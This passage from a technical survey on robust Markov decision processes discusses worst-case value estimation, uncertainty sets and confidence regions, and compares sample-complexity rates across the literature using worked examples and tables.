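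Wang and colleagues conclude that their method consistently outperforms episode resampling in small off-policy samples. The two-state results partly support this, since the method's intervals are narrower and their coverage is similar, but the cliff-walking results do not. With 50 episodes, the method's 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 72 percent of the time. With 100 episodes, they were both wider and less reliable than those from episode resampling. These gaps in coverage are too large to be chance, as the standard error of a coverage figure from 100 data sets is at most 5 percentage points.

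Small logs, like small pilot samples, are difficult for any bootstrap because they may lack the rare events that matter. If a state-action pair is missing because the behaviour policy never takes that action, the bootstrap interval can become very narrow around the wrong value as the log grows.

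## How a worst-case value is estimated from data

The estimates so far assume that the policy will run in the environment that produced the data, and that the data represent that environment reasonably well. If either assumption is in doubt, an analyst may want to know how badly the policy could do. The robust value measures this as the policy's lowest value over a set of transition models, called the uncertainty set.

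### The robust value and its Bellman equation

For a fixed policy and an uncertainty set U, the robust value is

V_rob(s) = min over all P in U of V_P(s),

where V_P is the policy's value function under the model P. Taken literally, this requires a search over all S rows of P at once. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) split it into one small search per state. Their method works if U is rectangular, meaning that each row has its own set of allowed distributions and the worst case can combine them freely. For a deterministic policy, the result is the robust Bellman equation,

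V_rob(s) = r(s) + γ · min over p in U(s) of the average of V_rob under p.

Here U(s) is the set of allowed rows for state s. Lowering the value of one state never raises the value of another, so the worst rows for all the states together form one model that gives the lowest value from every starting state.

Suppose a warm year makes a machine break down more often in summer and less often in winter, and a cold year does the reverse. A set containing only the models for these two years is not rectangular, because the worst summer and the worst winter belong to different years. The smallest rectangular set around them also contains a model in which breakdowns are frequent in both seasons.

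Rectangularity has two common forms. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the worst case is chosen separately for each state-action pair. In an s-rectangular set, which Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem studied in 2013, the actions in a state can share a limit on their total change. Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, compare a limit of ρ for each of A actions with a shared limit of A·ρ. The worst case may use the whole shared limit on one action, so a policy that always takes that action can face a change A times as large as under the separate limits.

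### Sampling error and future change

Analysts use robust values for two purposes. The first is to get a cautious lower bound on the ordinary value V. Here the uncertainty set is a confidence region around P̂ that accounts for sampling error and shrinks as n grows. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) calls such a bound safe if it is at most the true value with probability at least 1 − δ.

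In the second case, the set describes how the environment may differ once the policy is in use. Yang and colleagues give the example of learning a treatment policy for one hospital from another hospital's records. The analyst chooses the size of the set, and more data do not shrink it. The robust value is then the quantity to estimate, and its estimate from the data, V̂_rob, has its own sampling error.

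### Confidence regions and the cost of covering whole rows

For the first purpose, the simplest region contains every row within some L1 distance of the observed frequencies. The distance comes from the inequality for whole rows given earlier. With one action per state, Petrik and Russell's version is

√( 2·log(S·2^S/δ) / n ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the region contains every true row. When it does, the robust value is a lower bound for all policies at once. However, the radius is of order √(S/n), so the bound is loose for a single policy.

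In the earlier example with 100 equally likely next states, half worth 10 and half worth 0, the L1 radius is 0.124 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The worst case therefore moves 0.062 of probability from the states worth 10 to the states worth 0, which lowers the average next value by 0.62. For this one value function, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of only 0.19, even with a union bound over 100 states.

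With 10,000 states and the same n, the region includes distributions that put all the probability on bad states. The lower bound on the average is therefore 0, even though the plug-in average is still close to 5 and Hoeffding's margin has grown only to 0.25.

The factor 2^S is the number of possible sets of next states. If we knew how the states rank by value, we would need only the S sets that contain the best state, the best two, and so on. Petrik and Russell show that S can then replace 2^S, which cuts the radius in the example from 0.124 to 0.049. The ranking is usually unknown, so they use this result mainly to show how conservative the general region is.

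### Smaller sets and what they guarantee

A set can give a valid lower bound without containing the true model. Petrik and Russell prove that the bound holds if, at every state, the worst-case average of V_rob over the set is no larger than its average under the true model. This condition involves one number per state instead of a whole row of transition probabilities.

The difference is large when there are many next states. If a row has 100 possible next states and n is large, its sampling error is roughly normal in 99 dimensions. An ellipsoid around P̂ that contains the true row with probability 0.95 has a radius of about 11 standard deviations. For a single value function fixed in advance, a radius of 1.64 standard deviations gives a lower bound that holds with the same probability. The smaller ellipsoid almost never contains the true row, because the row also differs from P̂ in many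 other directions.

V_rob itself depends on the data, so the calculation for a fixed function does not apply directly. Petrik and Russell avoid this problem with Bayesian statistics. They start from a prior distribution over the possible rows and update it with the data to get a posterior distribution. Once the data are given, V_rob is fixed and only the true row remains random. The algorithm works as follows:

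1. Choose an initial value function. For each state-action pair, use posterior samples to find a level that its true average exceeds with probability 1 − δ/(S·A).
2. Build a set of rows whose worst-case average is no higher than that level.
3. Compute the best policy and its robust value function for these sets.
4. If the bound is valid for the new value function, stop. Otherwise add this function to the list, rebuild the sets so that they are valid for every function on the list, and return to step 3.

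The resulting lower bound is valid for the policy that the algorithm returns, with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. Unlike a bound from the L1 region, it relies on a prior and need not be valid for other policies. Petrik and Russell mention that Gupta had also constructed sets that are not confidence regions, but in a setting that does not readily carry over to Markov decision processes.

In *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024) put a quantile, known in finance as the value at risk, into the dynamic programming calculation instead of constructing a set of models. They show that their algorithm implicitly uses much smaller sets than Bayesian regions that must contain the true model.

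### The plug-in estimate for a fixed radius

For the second purpose, a common choice is to limit a row's total variation distance from the true row. This distance is half the L1 distance, and it equals the amount of probability that must move to turn one row into the other. We call the limit ρ because σ, which many papers use, already stands for a standard deviation here. The set for each state contains all rows within ρ of the true row, including rows that give positive probability to states the true row never reaches.

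The plug-in method puts P̂ at the centre of the set:

1. Estimate P̂ by counting.
2. Start with V = 0 in every state.
3. At each state, find the lowest average of V over all rows within ρ of the estimated row. The worst row takes probability ρ from the most valuable next states and gives it to the least valuable state.
4. Multiply this average by γ, add the reward, and use the result as the new V(s).
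5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until V stops changing.

Each round multiplies the distance to the solution by at most γ, as in the ordinary case. With γ = 0.99, 917 rounds are enough to come within 0.01 of the solution.

Step 3 looks like an optimisation over S probabilities, but it has an equivalent dual form with a single unknown number α. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, derive it from a result of Iyengar's. Let [V]_α be V with every value above α lowered to α, and let p̂ be the estimated row. The worst-case average is

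max over α of { average of [V]_α under p̂ − ρ·(α − min V) },

where α ranges from the smallest to the largest value of V.

Suppose the next states are worth 10, 6 and 2 with estimated probabilities 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40, some other state is worth 0, and ρ = 0.1. The ordinary average is 4.6. The worst row moves 0.1 of probability to the state worth 0, taking 0.05 from the state worth 10 and 0.05 from the state worth 6. The average falls by 0.8 to 3.8. In the dual form, the best α is 6. Lowering the 10 to 6 gives an average of 4.4, and subtracting 0.1 × 6 gives 3.8 again.

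### Why the inverse-square-root rate survives

In the dual form, the data affect only the average of [V]_α, because the second term contains the chosen radius and V but no estimated probabilities. So for a fixed V, the sampling error in the worst-case average is at most the largest error in the average of [V]_α over all α.

For one α, this is an ordinary average of n independent draws, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds its error. The same bound holds for all α simultaneously, because the average of [V]_α depends only on how often the next state's value falls below each level. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed and true frequencies differ by at most √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) at all levels at once. The error in the average is at most the integral of these differences over the range of V, so it is at most span(V)√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

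We can apply this to the true V_rob, which doesn't depend on the data. Since each round of the calculation shrinks differences by a factor of γ, one-step errors again accumulate by a factor of at most γ/(1−γ). With n samples per state and a deterministic policy chosen in advance,

max over s of |V̂_rob(s) − V_rob(s)| ≤ γ·span(V_rob)/(1−γ) × √( log(2S/δ) / (2n) ).

The number of states, S, appears only in the logarithm. An extra √S appears if a proof bounds the one-step error for every possible value function. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2021) uses such a bound to analyze learning a policy, but evaluating one fixed policy does not require one.

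The span of V_rob is often much smaller than that of V. From any state, the worst case can send the process to the least valuable state with probability ρ at every step, so an advantage over that state lasts about 1/ρ steps on average. The span of V_rob is at most 1/(1 − γ(1−ρ)). For γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, this is 9.2, compared with a bound of 100 for V. Shi and colleagues prove a similar bound, 1/(γ·max{1−γ, ρ}), and use it to obtain sharper error rates.

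They also replace the exact error formula with two inequalities. Let e be the vector of one-step errors, meaning the worst-case average of V_rob around P̂ minus the worst-case average around P. Then

γ(I − γP₂)⁻¹e ≤ V̂_rob − V_rob ≤ γ(I − γP₁)⁻¹e,

where P₁ and P₂ are the models in the set around P̂ that are worst for V_rob and V̂_rob. The one-step errors thus accumulate over the visits of a worst-case model, not those of P̂ itself. When n is large and the worst case is unique, the two bounds nearly coincide.

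Yang and colleagues proved that the estimate of the best achievable robust value is approximately normal in large samples, with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√n. Their result covers both forms of rectangularity and sets based on the L1 distance, the χ² divergence and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In their simulations with large samples, confidence intervals based on this result contained the robust value about as often as intended.

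### The machine under a worst case

Take the machine from the section on the horizon, with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.9966, and let ρ = 0.1. The worst case lowers the survival probability by 0.1, so

V_rob(1) = 1/(1 − γ(p − ρ)).

The estimate replaces p with p̂. The sampling error in the survival probability is still p̂ − p, because ρ cancels. To first order, the standard deviation of the estimated value is therefore γ·V_rob(1)²·√(p(1−p)/n).

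| | Ordinary value | Robust value |
|---|---|---|
| Survival probability in the relevant model | 0.9966 | 0.8966 |
| Value of a working machine | 75 | 8.9 |
| Standard deviation of the next state's value | 4.34 | 0.52 |
| Standard deviation of the estimated value | 323/√n | 4.5/√n |

The standard deviation of the estimate falls by a factor of 71, or 8.4 squared. One factor of 8.4 arises because a working machine is now worth less, so a breakdown loses less value. The other arises because the machine spends less time earning in the worst case, so the same error in p̂ recurs over fewer steps.

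The improvement also appears in small samples. A record of 100 working steps contains no breakdown 71 percent of the time. When it contains none, the ordinary plug-in value is 100, which is 25 too high, while the robust estimate is 9.17, which is only 0.27 too high.

However, the two columns estimate different quantities. If the environment does not change, the machine's value is 75, and a precise estimate of 8.9 does not help to determine it. For comparison, the next table shows results for a confidence region, using Petrik and Russell's L1 region with δ = 0.05 and assuming that the observed frequency equals p.

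| Samples per state | Plug-in value (standard deviation) | Lower bound from the confidence region | Robust value with ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 75 (3.2) | 34 | 8.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 75 (0.32) | 67 | 8.9 |
| 100,000,000 | 75 (0.03) | 74 | 8.9 |

The lower bound approaches 75, but the robust value never does. (With only two states, the bound is loose mainly because Hoeffding's inequality ignores how rare breakdowns are.)

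The choice of ρ therefore deserves more attention than the sampling error. Even a radius of 0.1 raises the breakdown probability by a factor of about 30, from 0.0034 to 0.1034.

### Sets that multiply probabilities

*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Bennett, Kallus and colleagues, 2024) instead limits the relative change in each transition probability, which may rise or fall by a factor of at most Λ. Impossible transitions therefore stay impossible. The worst-case average is 1/Λ times the ordinary average plus (1 − 1/Λ) times the average over the worst 1/(Λ+1) of outcomes. For Λ = 2, it is half the ordinary average plus half the average over the worst third.

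If the machine's breakdown probability can double, its robust value is 60. The standard deviation of the estimate is about 413/√n, compared with 323/√n for the ordinary value. The worst case doubles the estimated breakdown probability, which also doubles its sampling error. The lower value of a working machine offsets only part of this increase. So a robust value can be harder to estimate than an ordinary one, depending on the set.

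Sets based on the χ² divergence can also amplify errors. Chen and colleagues explain that the dual form subtracts a penalty of √(ρ·variance of [V]_α), with the variance estimated from the data. Suppose ρ = 1 and the next state is worth 0 with probability 0.0001 and 1 otherwise. The true penalty is 0.01. With n = 10,000, there is a 37 percent chance that the data contain no bad outcome, in which case the estimated penalty is zero. This error of 0.01 is a hundred times the error in the ordinary average. For a fixed process, the error again shrinks in proportion to 1/√n once n is large enough for the data to contain many bad outcomes.

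Bennett and colleagues' estimator is designed for logged data and large or continuous state spaces. It combines estimates of the worst-case Q-function, the threshold that separates the worst outcomes from the rest, and how often the policy would visit each state under the worst-case model. Combining them makes the result insensitive to small errors in each one. If the three estimates converge fast enough, the final estimate behaves as though they were known exactly, and its large-sample variance is the lowest possible for a broad class of estimators. If some of them converge to the wrong values, the final estimate can still be a valid lower bound, though a looser one.

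The variance depends on how well the log covers the states that the policy would visit in the worst case, so even data collected with the evaluated policy may have poor coverage. For example, suppose a broken machine is repaired with probability 0.1 per step, and only the breakdown probability is uncertain. With the original breakdown probability of 0.0034, the machine is broken in about 3 percent of recorded steps. If the breakdown probability rises by 0.1, the machine is broken about half the time, and the repair probability matters far more. But a log of 10,000 steps contains only about 330 steps from which to estimate the repair probability.

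### When the worst case cannot be chosen state by state

Rectangular sets often make the worst-case value too low because they allow every row to be at its worst at once. Suppose the policy visits 100 states once each, and the sampling error at each state adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 to the value. The total error then has a standard deviation of 10, so the value is overestimated by more than 20 only about 2 percent of the time. A rectangular set that allows two standard deviations at every state lowers the value by 200.

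A non-rectangular set could limit the total deviation instead, but the robust Bellman equation then no longer applies. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved that computing the robust value of even a fixed policy is strongly NP-hard for general convex sets. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can compute or approximate this value. This computational difficulty would remain even if the true transition probabilities were known.

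This hardness proof does not apply to all non-rectangular sets. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies sets with a single limit β on the distance between whole transition models, measured in an L_p norm such as L2, the ordinary Euclidean distance. The hardness proof translates a difficult integer programming problem into an uncertainty set with many linear constraints. An L_p ball does not have this structure when p > 1. When p = 1, the translation works, but the resulting integer problem has only one constraint and is easy to solve.

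Kumar and colleagues treat the limit as a budget that the worst case divides among the rows. Each division gives an (s,a)-rectangular set, and the whole ball is the union of these sets. In each of them, the worst model subtracts b(s)·k(s′) from the probability of moving from s to s′, where b(s) is the budget spent on state s and k is a direction common to all rows. For a deterministic policy and one starting state, the robust value is

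V − γ × max over b and k of (k·V)(d·b) / (1 + γ k·V_b).

Here d contains the expected discounted visits in the original model, V_b is the value function with b as the reward, and the dot means the sum of products over states. For the machine, subtracting 0.1 from the survival probability gives 75 − 0.099 × 75²/(1 + 0.099 × 75) = 8.9, as before.

The formula needs only quantities from the original model. Kumar and colleagues use it to build evaluation algorithms that clearly outperform brute-force search in their experiments, and they describe these problems as potentially tractable. Their analysis assumes that β is small enough to keep every probability from becoming negative. This assumption is a serious restriction for estimated models, because P̂ gives probability zero to every next state that the data do not contain. Subtracting any amount from these zeros makes them negative, so the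 calculated worst case may be a model that cannot exist.

In at least one setting, the least conservative set for sampling error is non-rectangular. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2025) considers the long-run average reward of a policy, with data from a single logged trajectory of T steps. Its set contains all models whose transition frequencies under the behaviour policy are within a distance r of the observed ones. The distance is similar to a Kullback–Leibler divergence between rows, weighted by how often the log visits each row, so all rows share the single limit r.

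The probability that the resulting estimate exceeds the true average reward falls roughly as e^(−rT). Li and colleagues proved that, in large samples, no estimator with this guarantee is less conservative. For a fixed r, more data raise the confidence but do not shrink the set, so the estimate stays somewhat pessimistic however long the log is. Computing it requires solving a non-rectangular robust problem. Their randomised algorithm for this can take exponential time in the number of states and actions, although it performed well in their experiments.

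## Robust and non-robust rates compared

For rectangular uncertainty sets, researchers have worked out how much data robust problems need, mostly for learning a policy. Robust learning can need less or far more data than ordinary learning, depending on how the set limits changes in the transition probabilities.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Two rates are comparable only if they are for the same task, since a learned policy can be optimal while its value is unknown. For example, if each state has only one action, every learner finds the optimal policy without any data.

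The sample counts must match too. Shi and colleagues use N for the number of samples per state-action pair, while *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2022) uses N for the total number of transitions.

All the rates below assume rewards between 0 and 1, but the error measures differ. The 2022 bounds of Yang and colleagues apply to the average value over a starting distribution, while Shi and colleagues' upper bounds hold for every starting state. Average-reward results measure error per step, so at γ = 0.99 an error of 0.01 per step corresponds to about 1 in discounted value.

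The same radius ρ also allows larger changes in probability for some uncertainty sets than for others. With ρ = 0.1, the worst case can raise the probability of a bad outcome from 0.01 to 0.11 under total variation, to 0.08 under the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and to 0.04 under the χ² divergence. An L1 radius is twice the total variation radius for the same set.

Even when all of this matches, the robust and ordinary problems have different targets.

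### From S² to S

In the early bounds for learning a robust policy from a simulator, the total number of samples N is proportional to S²·A. Shi and colleagues list Panaganti and Kalathil's rate for total variation as S²·A/((1−γ)⁴ε²), and Yang and colleagues' 2022 rate for L1 sets is the same apart from a factor that depends on the radius. Non-robust learning needs only S·A/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, up to logarithmic factors.

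The extra factor of S comes from covering too many value functions. The estimated robust value function depends on the data, so a simple proof bounds the one-step error for every value function it could be. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the possible values lie on a grid with spacing 0.01. Each state then has about 10,000 possible values, so 100 states have 10,000^100 possible value functions, and the logarithm of this number is 921. For one value function fixed in advance, a union bound over the 100 states gives a logarithmic term of only log(2S/δ) = 8.3 at δ = 0.05, so covering the grid requires about 112 times as many samples.

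Yang and colleagues (2022) cover policies instead. They bound the learned policy's shortfall by twice the largest evaluation error over all policies. In the ordinary problem, accuracy for all policies requires an extra factor of S (see the section on the number of states), so this approach can't avoid the factor when ρ is close to zero.

Shi and colleagues need to evaluate only two policies accurately: the policy with the best true worst-case performance and the learned policy. The first policy's robust value function doesn't depend on the data. For the learned policy, they adapt a technique from non-robust learning that removes one state's samples from the model at a time. This makes their bounds proportional to S.

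The s-rectangular case is harder because the worst case can concentrate the shared limit on one action, so the best policy may have to randomise. Yang and colleagues' 2022 rates for these sets grow as S²·A² for the L1 distance and the KL divergence, and as S²·A³ for χ².

Li, Wang and Si (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this to

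N of order S·A / ((1−γ)⁴·p·ε²),

where p is the smallest positive transition probability. (Their abstract leaves out p, but their table of rates includes it.) The rate applies to KL sets and to a related family that includes χ², for every radius. It concerns estimating the best achievable robust value, and the proof analyses how sensitive the worst-case average is to changes in the probabilities instead of covering all randomised policies.

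### Why total variation can need less data

For (s,a)-rectangular total variation sets, Shi and colleagues proved that learning requires

N of order S·A / ((1−γ)²·max{1−γ, ρ}·ε²).

The upper and lower bounds on the robust rate match up to logarithmic factors. When ρ is below 1−γ, the robust rate is the same as the non-robust rate. At γ = 0.99, the robust rate is ten times smaller than the non-robust rate for ρ = 0.1 and fifty times smaller for ρ = 0.5.

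The error is smaller in the robust problem because the robust value function has a smaller span. The total-variance argument also works in the worst-case model, so the error is of order √(span/n)/(1−γ) in both problems.

Two factors of the horizon remain because errors can still recur throughout it, as in the following process, modelled on Shi and colleagues' lower bound. State 1 gives a reward of 1 per step, and the process never leaves it. State 0 gives no reward and leads to state 1 with probability 0.15. With ρ = 0.1, the worst case lowers this probability to 0.05 and adds a probability of 0.1 of falling back from state 1 to state 0. The process then keeps returning to state 0, where the same error in the estimated probability applies again.

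At γ = 0.99, the robust values of the two states are 31.2 and 37.5, so each wrong transition changes the value by only 6.3. But the error recurs so often that the estimated robust value of state 0 has a standard deviation of 153/√n. The standard deviation for the ordinary value is 14/√n, so estimating the robust value to the same accuracy takes about 120 times as much data.

This doesn't contradict the smaller rate, because each rate describes the hardest process for its own problem. The machine from the section on the horizon is close to the hardest process for the ordinary value. Its standard deviation falls from 323/√n to 4.5/√n in the worst case.

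The comparison also changes if we measure the error as a fraction f of the largest possible span. Then ε is f/(1−γ) in the ordinary problem and about f/ρ in the robust one. Substituting these into the two rates gives 1/((1−γ)f²) and ρ/((1−γ)²f²) samples per pair. At γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, the robust problem then needs ten times as much data as the ordinary one, instead of a tenth as much.

### Why χ² and Kullback–Leibler sets can need more

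Suppose a bad outcome has probability b. Under total variation, the worst case raises it to b + ρ, so an error in the estimate of b causes an equal error in the worst-case probability. Under χ², the worst case is b + √(ρb(1−b)), which is steep near b = 0, so a small error in b there causes a much larger error in the worst-case probability. Under KL, the worst case is the largest x for which KL(x‖b) ≤ ρ, which is even steeper near b = 0.

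The table gives √n times the standard deviation of the estimated worst-case probability, for ρ = 0.1. The figures are first-order approximations for n well above 1/b.

| True probability b | Total variation | χ² | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.16 | 1.27 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.16 | 5.8 |

As the outcome becomes rarer, the error goes to zero under total variation, levels off at √ρ/2 under χ², and grows as 1/√b under KL, up to logarithmic factors. The required sample size depends on the square of this error, so under KL it grows roughly as 1/b, which is why KL rates contain the smallest positive transition probability.

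For χ² sets, Shi and colleagues proved that on the order of S·A·(1+ρ)/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples are enough for robust learning. When ρ is about 1, their lower bound has the same order, so robust learning needs 1/(1−γ) times as much data as ordinary learning.

A very reliable machine shows where this factor comes from. Suppose it breaks with probability 0.00001 per step, γ = 0.99 and ρ = 1. The worst case raises the breakdown probability to 0.0032, which lowers the machine's value from 99.9 to 76.1. The standard deviation of the estimate is about 31/√n for the ordinary value and 2,900/√n for the robust one. The robust figure is nine times the 323/√n of the machine that was hard to evaluate in the ordinary problem, so the same accuracy requires about 80 times as much data. With 10,000 recorded steps, there is a 90 percent chance of seeing no breakdown. If none is seen, both estimates are 100, which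 is nearly right for the ordinary value but 24 too high for the robust one.

For very large ρ, the lower bound grows in proportion to ρ. This is because an outcome can become certain in the worst case if its probability is at least 1/(1+ρ), and determining whether its probability reaches that threshold takes at least on the order of ρ samples.

Between these two cases, it is unknown whether robust or ordinary learning needs more samples. At γ = 0.99 and ρ = 10, leaving out constants and logarithms, the lower bound for robust learning is 68,000/ε² samples per pair and the upper bound is 1.1 billion/ε². Ordinary learning needs 1 million/ε², which falls between the two bounds.

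A variant replaces the hard limit with a penalty of λ times the χ² divergence for departing from the estimated model. For this variant, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation*, bound the plug-in error in the best achievable robust value. With n samples per pair it is of order

max{ 1/(λ(1−γ)²), λ } / ((1−γ)√n),

up to logarithms, with no power of S. Here λ acts much like 1/ρ. The bound grows without limit as λ increases, although the penalised value approaches the ordinary one, so it must be loose for large λ. (The same paper quotes the 2022 rate for χ² sets with S in place of S², but the table in the 2022 paper has S².)

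The first KL bounds were much worse than the sensitivity calculation suggests. Shi and Chi list two early rates that grow exponentially in 1/(1−γ), one of them from Panaganti and Kalathil. If the constant in the exponent is 1, the exponential factor is about 10^43 at γ = 0.99. Yang and colleagues (2022) replaced the exponential with 1/p², which showed that robust learning is not exponentially harder than ordinary learning.

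Their rate and several others also contain a factor of 1/ρ², which suggests that a very small uncertainty set requires a very large amount of data. That can't be a property of the problem, because the robust value approaches the ordinary value as ρ goes to zero. Li and colleagues' 2025 rate doesn't contain this factor.

### Coverage under a worst-case model

If the log contains N independent transitions and each state-action pair makes up at least a fraction d_m of them on average, Shi and colleagues' learning rates still hold with S·A replaced by 1/d_m, for both total variation and χ². The same replacement applies in the non-robust problem.

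Shi and Chi dropped the requirement that the log cover every pair. Their robust coverage coefficient C_rob is the largest ratio, over all pairs and all models in the uncertainty set, of the best robust policy's share of visits to a pair to the log's share. The policy's share is capped at 1/S, so the coefficient can be as small as 1/S. It is infinite if the log lacks a pair that the policy would visit in one of the models, and it is at most A if the log covers all pairs evenly.

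In the previous section's machine-repair example, the machine is broken in 3.3 percent of recorded steps but about half the time in the worst case. Even if the log comes from the policy we want to use, the coefficient is therefore 0.5/0.033, or about 15, instead of 1.

Shi and Chi's algorithm learns a policy by robust value iteration and subtracts a penalty from the estimated values of state-action pairs with little data. Their table lists the following bounds on the total number of transitions for KL sets, up to logarithmic factors and for small ε. Here p* is the smallest positive transition probability in the original model under the best robust policy.

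| Bound | Radius | Total transitions N |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for their algorithm | any | S·C_rob / ((1−γ)⁴·p*·ρ²·ε²) |
| Needed by any algorithm | at most of order 1−γ | S·C_rob / ((1−γ)³·ε²) |
| Needed by any algorithm | about log(1/p*) | S·C_rob / ((1−γ)²·p*·ρ²·ε²) |

At the larger radius, an outcome with probability p* can become certain in the worst case. The upper and lower bounds there differ by a factor of 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99, but both show that rare transitions matter. The gap is much wider at small radii, and with ρ = p* = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the upper bound is 100 million times the lower one.

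### Average rewards

For continuing tasks, the long-run average reward per step replaces the discounted sum. Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, determined the rate for learning a policy with total variation sets, up to logarithms. The rate depends on how much the reward earned beyond the long-run average differs between starting states. Let H₀ be the largest such difference for the ordinary optimum, and H_ρ the largest for the robust optimum.

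When ε is at least of order ρH₀, the total number of samples is of order S·A·min{H₀, H_ρ}/ε². For smaller ε, an additional S·A·ρH_ρ²/ε² samples are necessary. The threshold exists because the best robust average reward is at most ρH₀ below the best ordinary one. With H₀ = 10 and ρ = 0.001, the difference is at most 0.01 per step. Someone who tolerates a larger error can solve the ordinary problem and ignore the uncertainty set.

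The theorem also holds when some pairs have a radius smaller than ρ. If all pairs have the same radius, H_ρ is at most about 1/ρ, by the same argument as for the discounted span. The additional term is then at most S·A·H_ρ/ε².

*Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and Si, 2026) covers more kinds of uncertainty sets, including s-rectangular ones, under weaker assumptions about which states can reach each other. Estimating the best robust average reward takes on the order of S·A·H_ρ²/(p·ε²) samples in total, and the bound for learning a policy has p² instead of p. For total variation, the rate of Yang and colleagues (2026) contains no p, so the factor is unnecessary in that case, at least under Yang and colleagues' stronger assumptions.

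For a fixed policy, Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal (2025) proved in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* that the number of samples grows as 1/ε², up to logarithms. Their method repeatedly updates its estimate with new samples, without building a model. Lu and colleagues list the full rate as S·A·t²/((1−κ)²ε²), where t bounds the time until the starting state has little effect on the process, and κ < 1 is the factor by which each exact update shrinks the error.

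### The rates in one table

The total number of samples N is the product of the entries for states and actions, horizon, and radius, divided by ε². The table omits constants and logarithms. All rates are upper bounds for rewards in [0,1], and a dash means the rate is usually quoted without a condition. "Value" means estimating the best achievable value.

| Work | Formulation | Set | Task | Data | States, actions | Horizon | Radius, rare transitions | Minimum sample size |
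|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurek and Chen | ordinary | none | learning; evaluation with A = 1 | simulator | S·A | 1/(1−γ)³ | 1 | none |
| Panaganti and Kalathil | (s,a) | total variation | learning | simulator | S²·A | 1/(1−γ)⁴ | 1 | — |
| Panaganti and Kalathil | (s,a) | χ² | learning | simulator | S²·A | 1/(1−γ)⁴ | 1+ρ | — |
| Panaganti and Kalathil | (s,a) | KL | learning | simulator | S²·A | exp(O(1/(1−γ)))/(1−γ)⁴ | 1/ρ² | small ε |
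| Yang and colleagues, 2022 | (s,a) | L1 | learning | simulator | S²·A | 1/(1−γ)⁴ | (2+ρ)²/ρ² | — |
| Yang and colleagues, 2022 | (s,a) | χ² | learning | simulator | S²·A | 1/(1−γ)⁴ | (1+ρ)²/(√(1+ρ)−1)² | — |
| Yang and colleagues, 2022 | (s,a) | KL | learning | simulator | S²·A | 1/(1−γ)⁴ | 1/(ρ²p²) | — |
| Yang and colleagues, 2022 | s | L1, χ², KL | learning | simulator | S²·A²; S²·A³ for χ² | 1/(1−γ)⁴ | as for (s,a) | — |
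| Shi and colleagues | (s,a) | total variation | learning | simulator | S·A | 1/(1−γ)² | 1/max{1−γ, ρ} | n of order 1/(1−γ)² |
| Shi and colleagues | (s,a) | χ² | learning | simulator | S·A | 1/(1−γ)⁴ | 1+ρ | none for ε ≤ 1/(1−γ) |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | s | KL, χ² family | value | simulator | S·A | 1/(1−γ)⁴ | 1/p | — |
| Shi and Chi | (s,a) | KL | learning | log | S·C_rob | 1/(1−γ)⁴ | 1/(p*ρ²) | independent of ε |
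| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | average, (s,a) | total variation | learning | simulator | S·A | min{H₀, H_ρ} | adds ρH_ρ² to the horizon factor for small ε | — |
| Lu and colleagues | average, (s,a) and s | KL, χ² family, total variation, Wasserstein | value | simulator | S·A | H_ρ² | 1/p | — |
| Xu and colleagues | average, (s,a) | total variation, Wasserstein | evaluation | simulator | S·A | t²/(1−κ)² | 1 | — |

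The entries for Panaganti and Kalathil follow the lists in Shi and colleagues (total variation and χ²) and in Shi and Chi (KL).

### What follows for evaluating a fixed policy

A bound on the error in the estimated value of the best policy also applies to any deterministic policy chosen in advance, because we can delete every action that policy doesn't take. We did this by setting A = 1 in Zurek and Chen's theorem. Without such a bound, a guarantee for learning does not by itself limit the evaluation error.

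For total variation, Shi and colleagues' proof contains such a bound. With n samples per state and probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the robust value is at most

160·√( L / ((1−γ)²·max{1−γ, ρ}·n) ) + 8L / ((1−γ)²n), with L = log(18Sn/δ),

once n is at least 16·log(Sn/δ)/(1−γ)². Evaluating a fixed policy is therefore possible at the same rate as learning.

The simpler bound from the previous section, based on Hoeffding's inequality, grows faster with the span but has much smaller constants. For S = 100, δ = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, Shi and colleagues' bound requires about 3.6 million samples per state. At 4 million, their error bound is 128, which is more than the largest possible value of 100. The Hoeffding bound with the same number of samples is 0.92.

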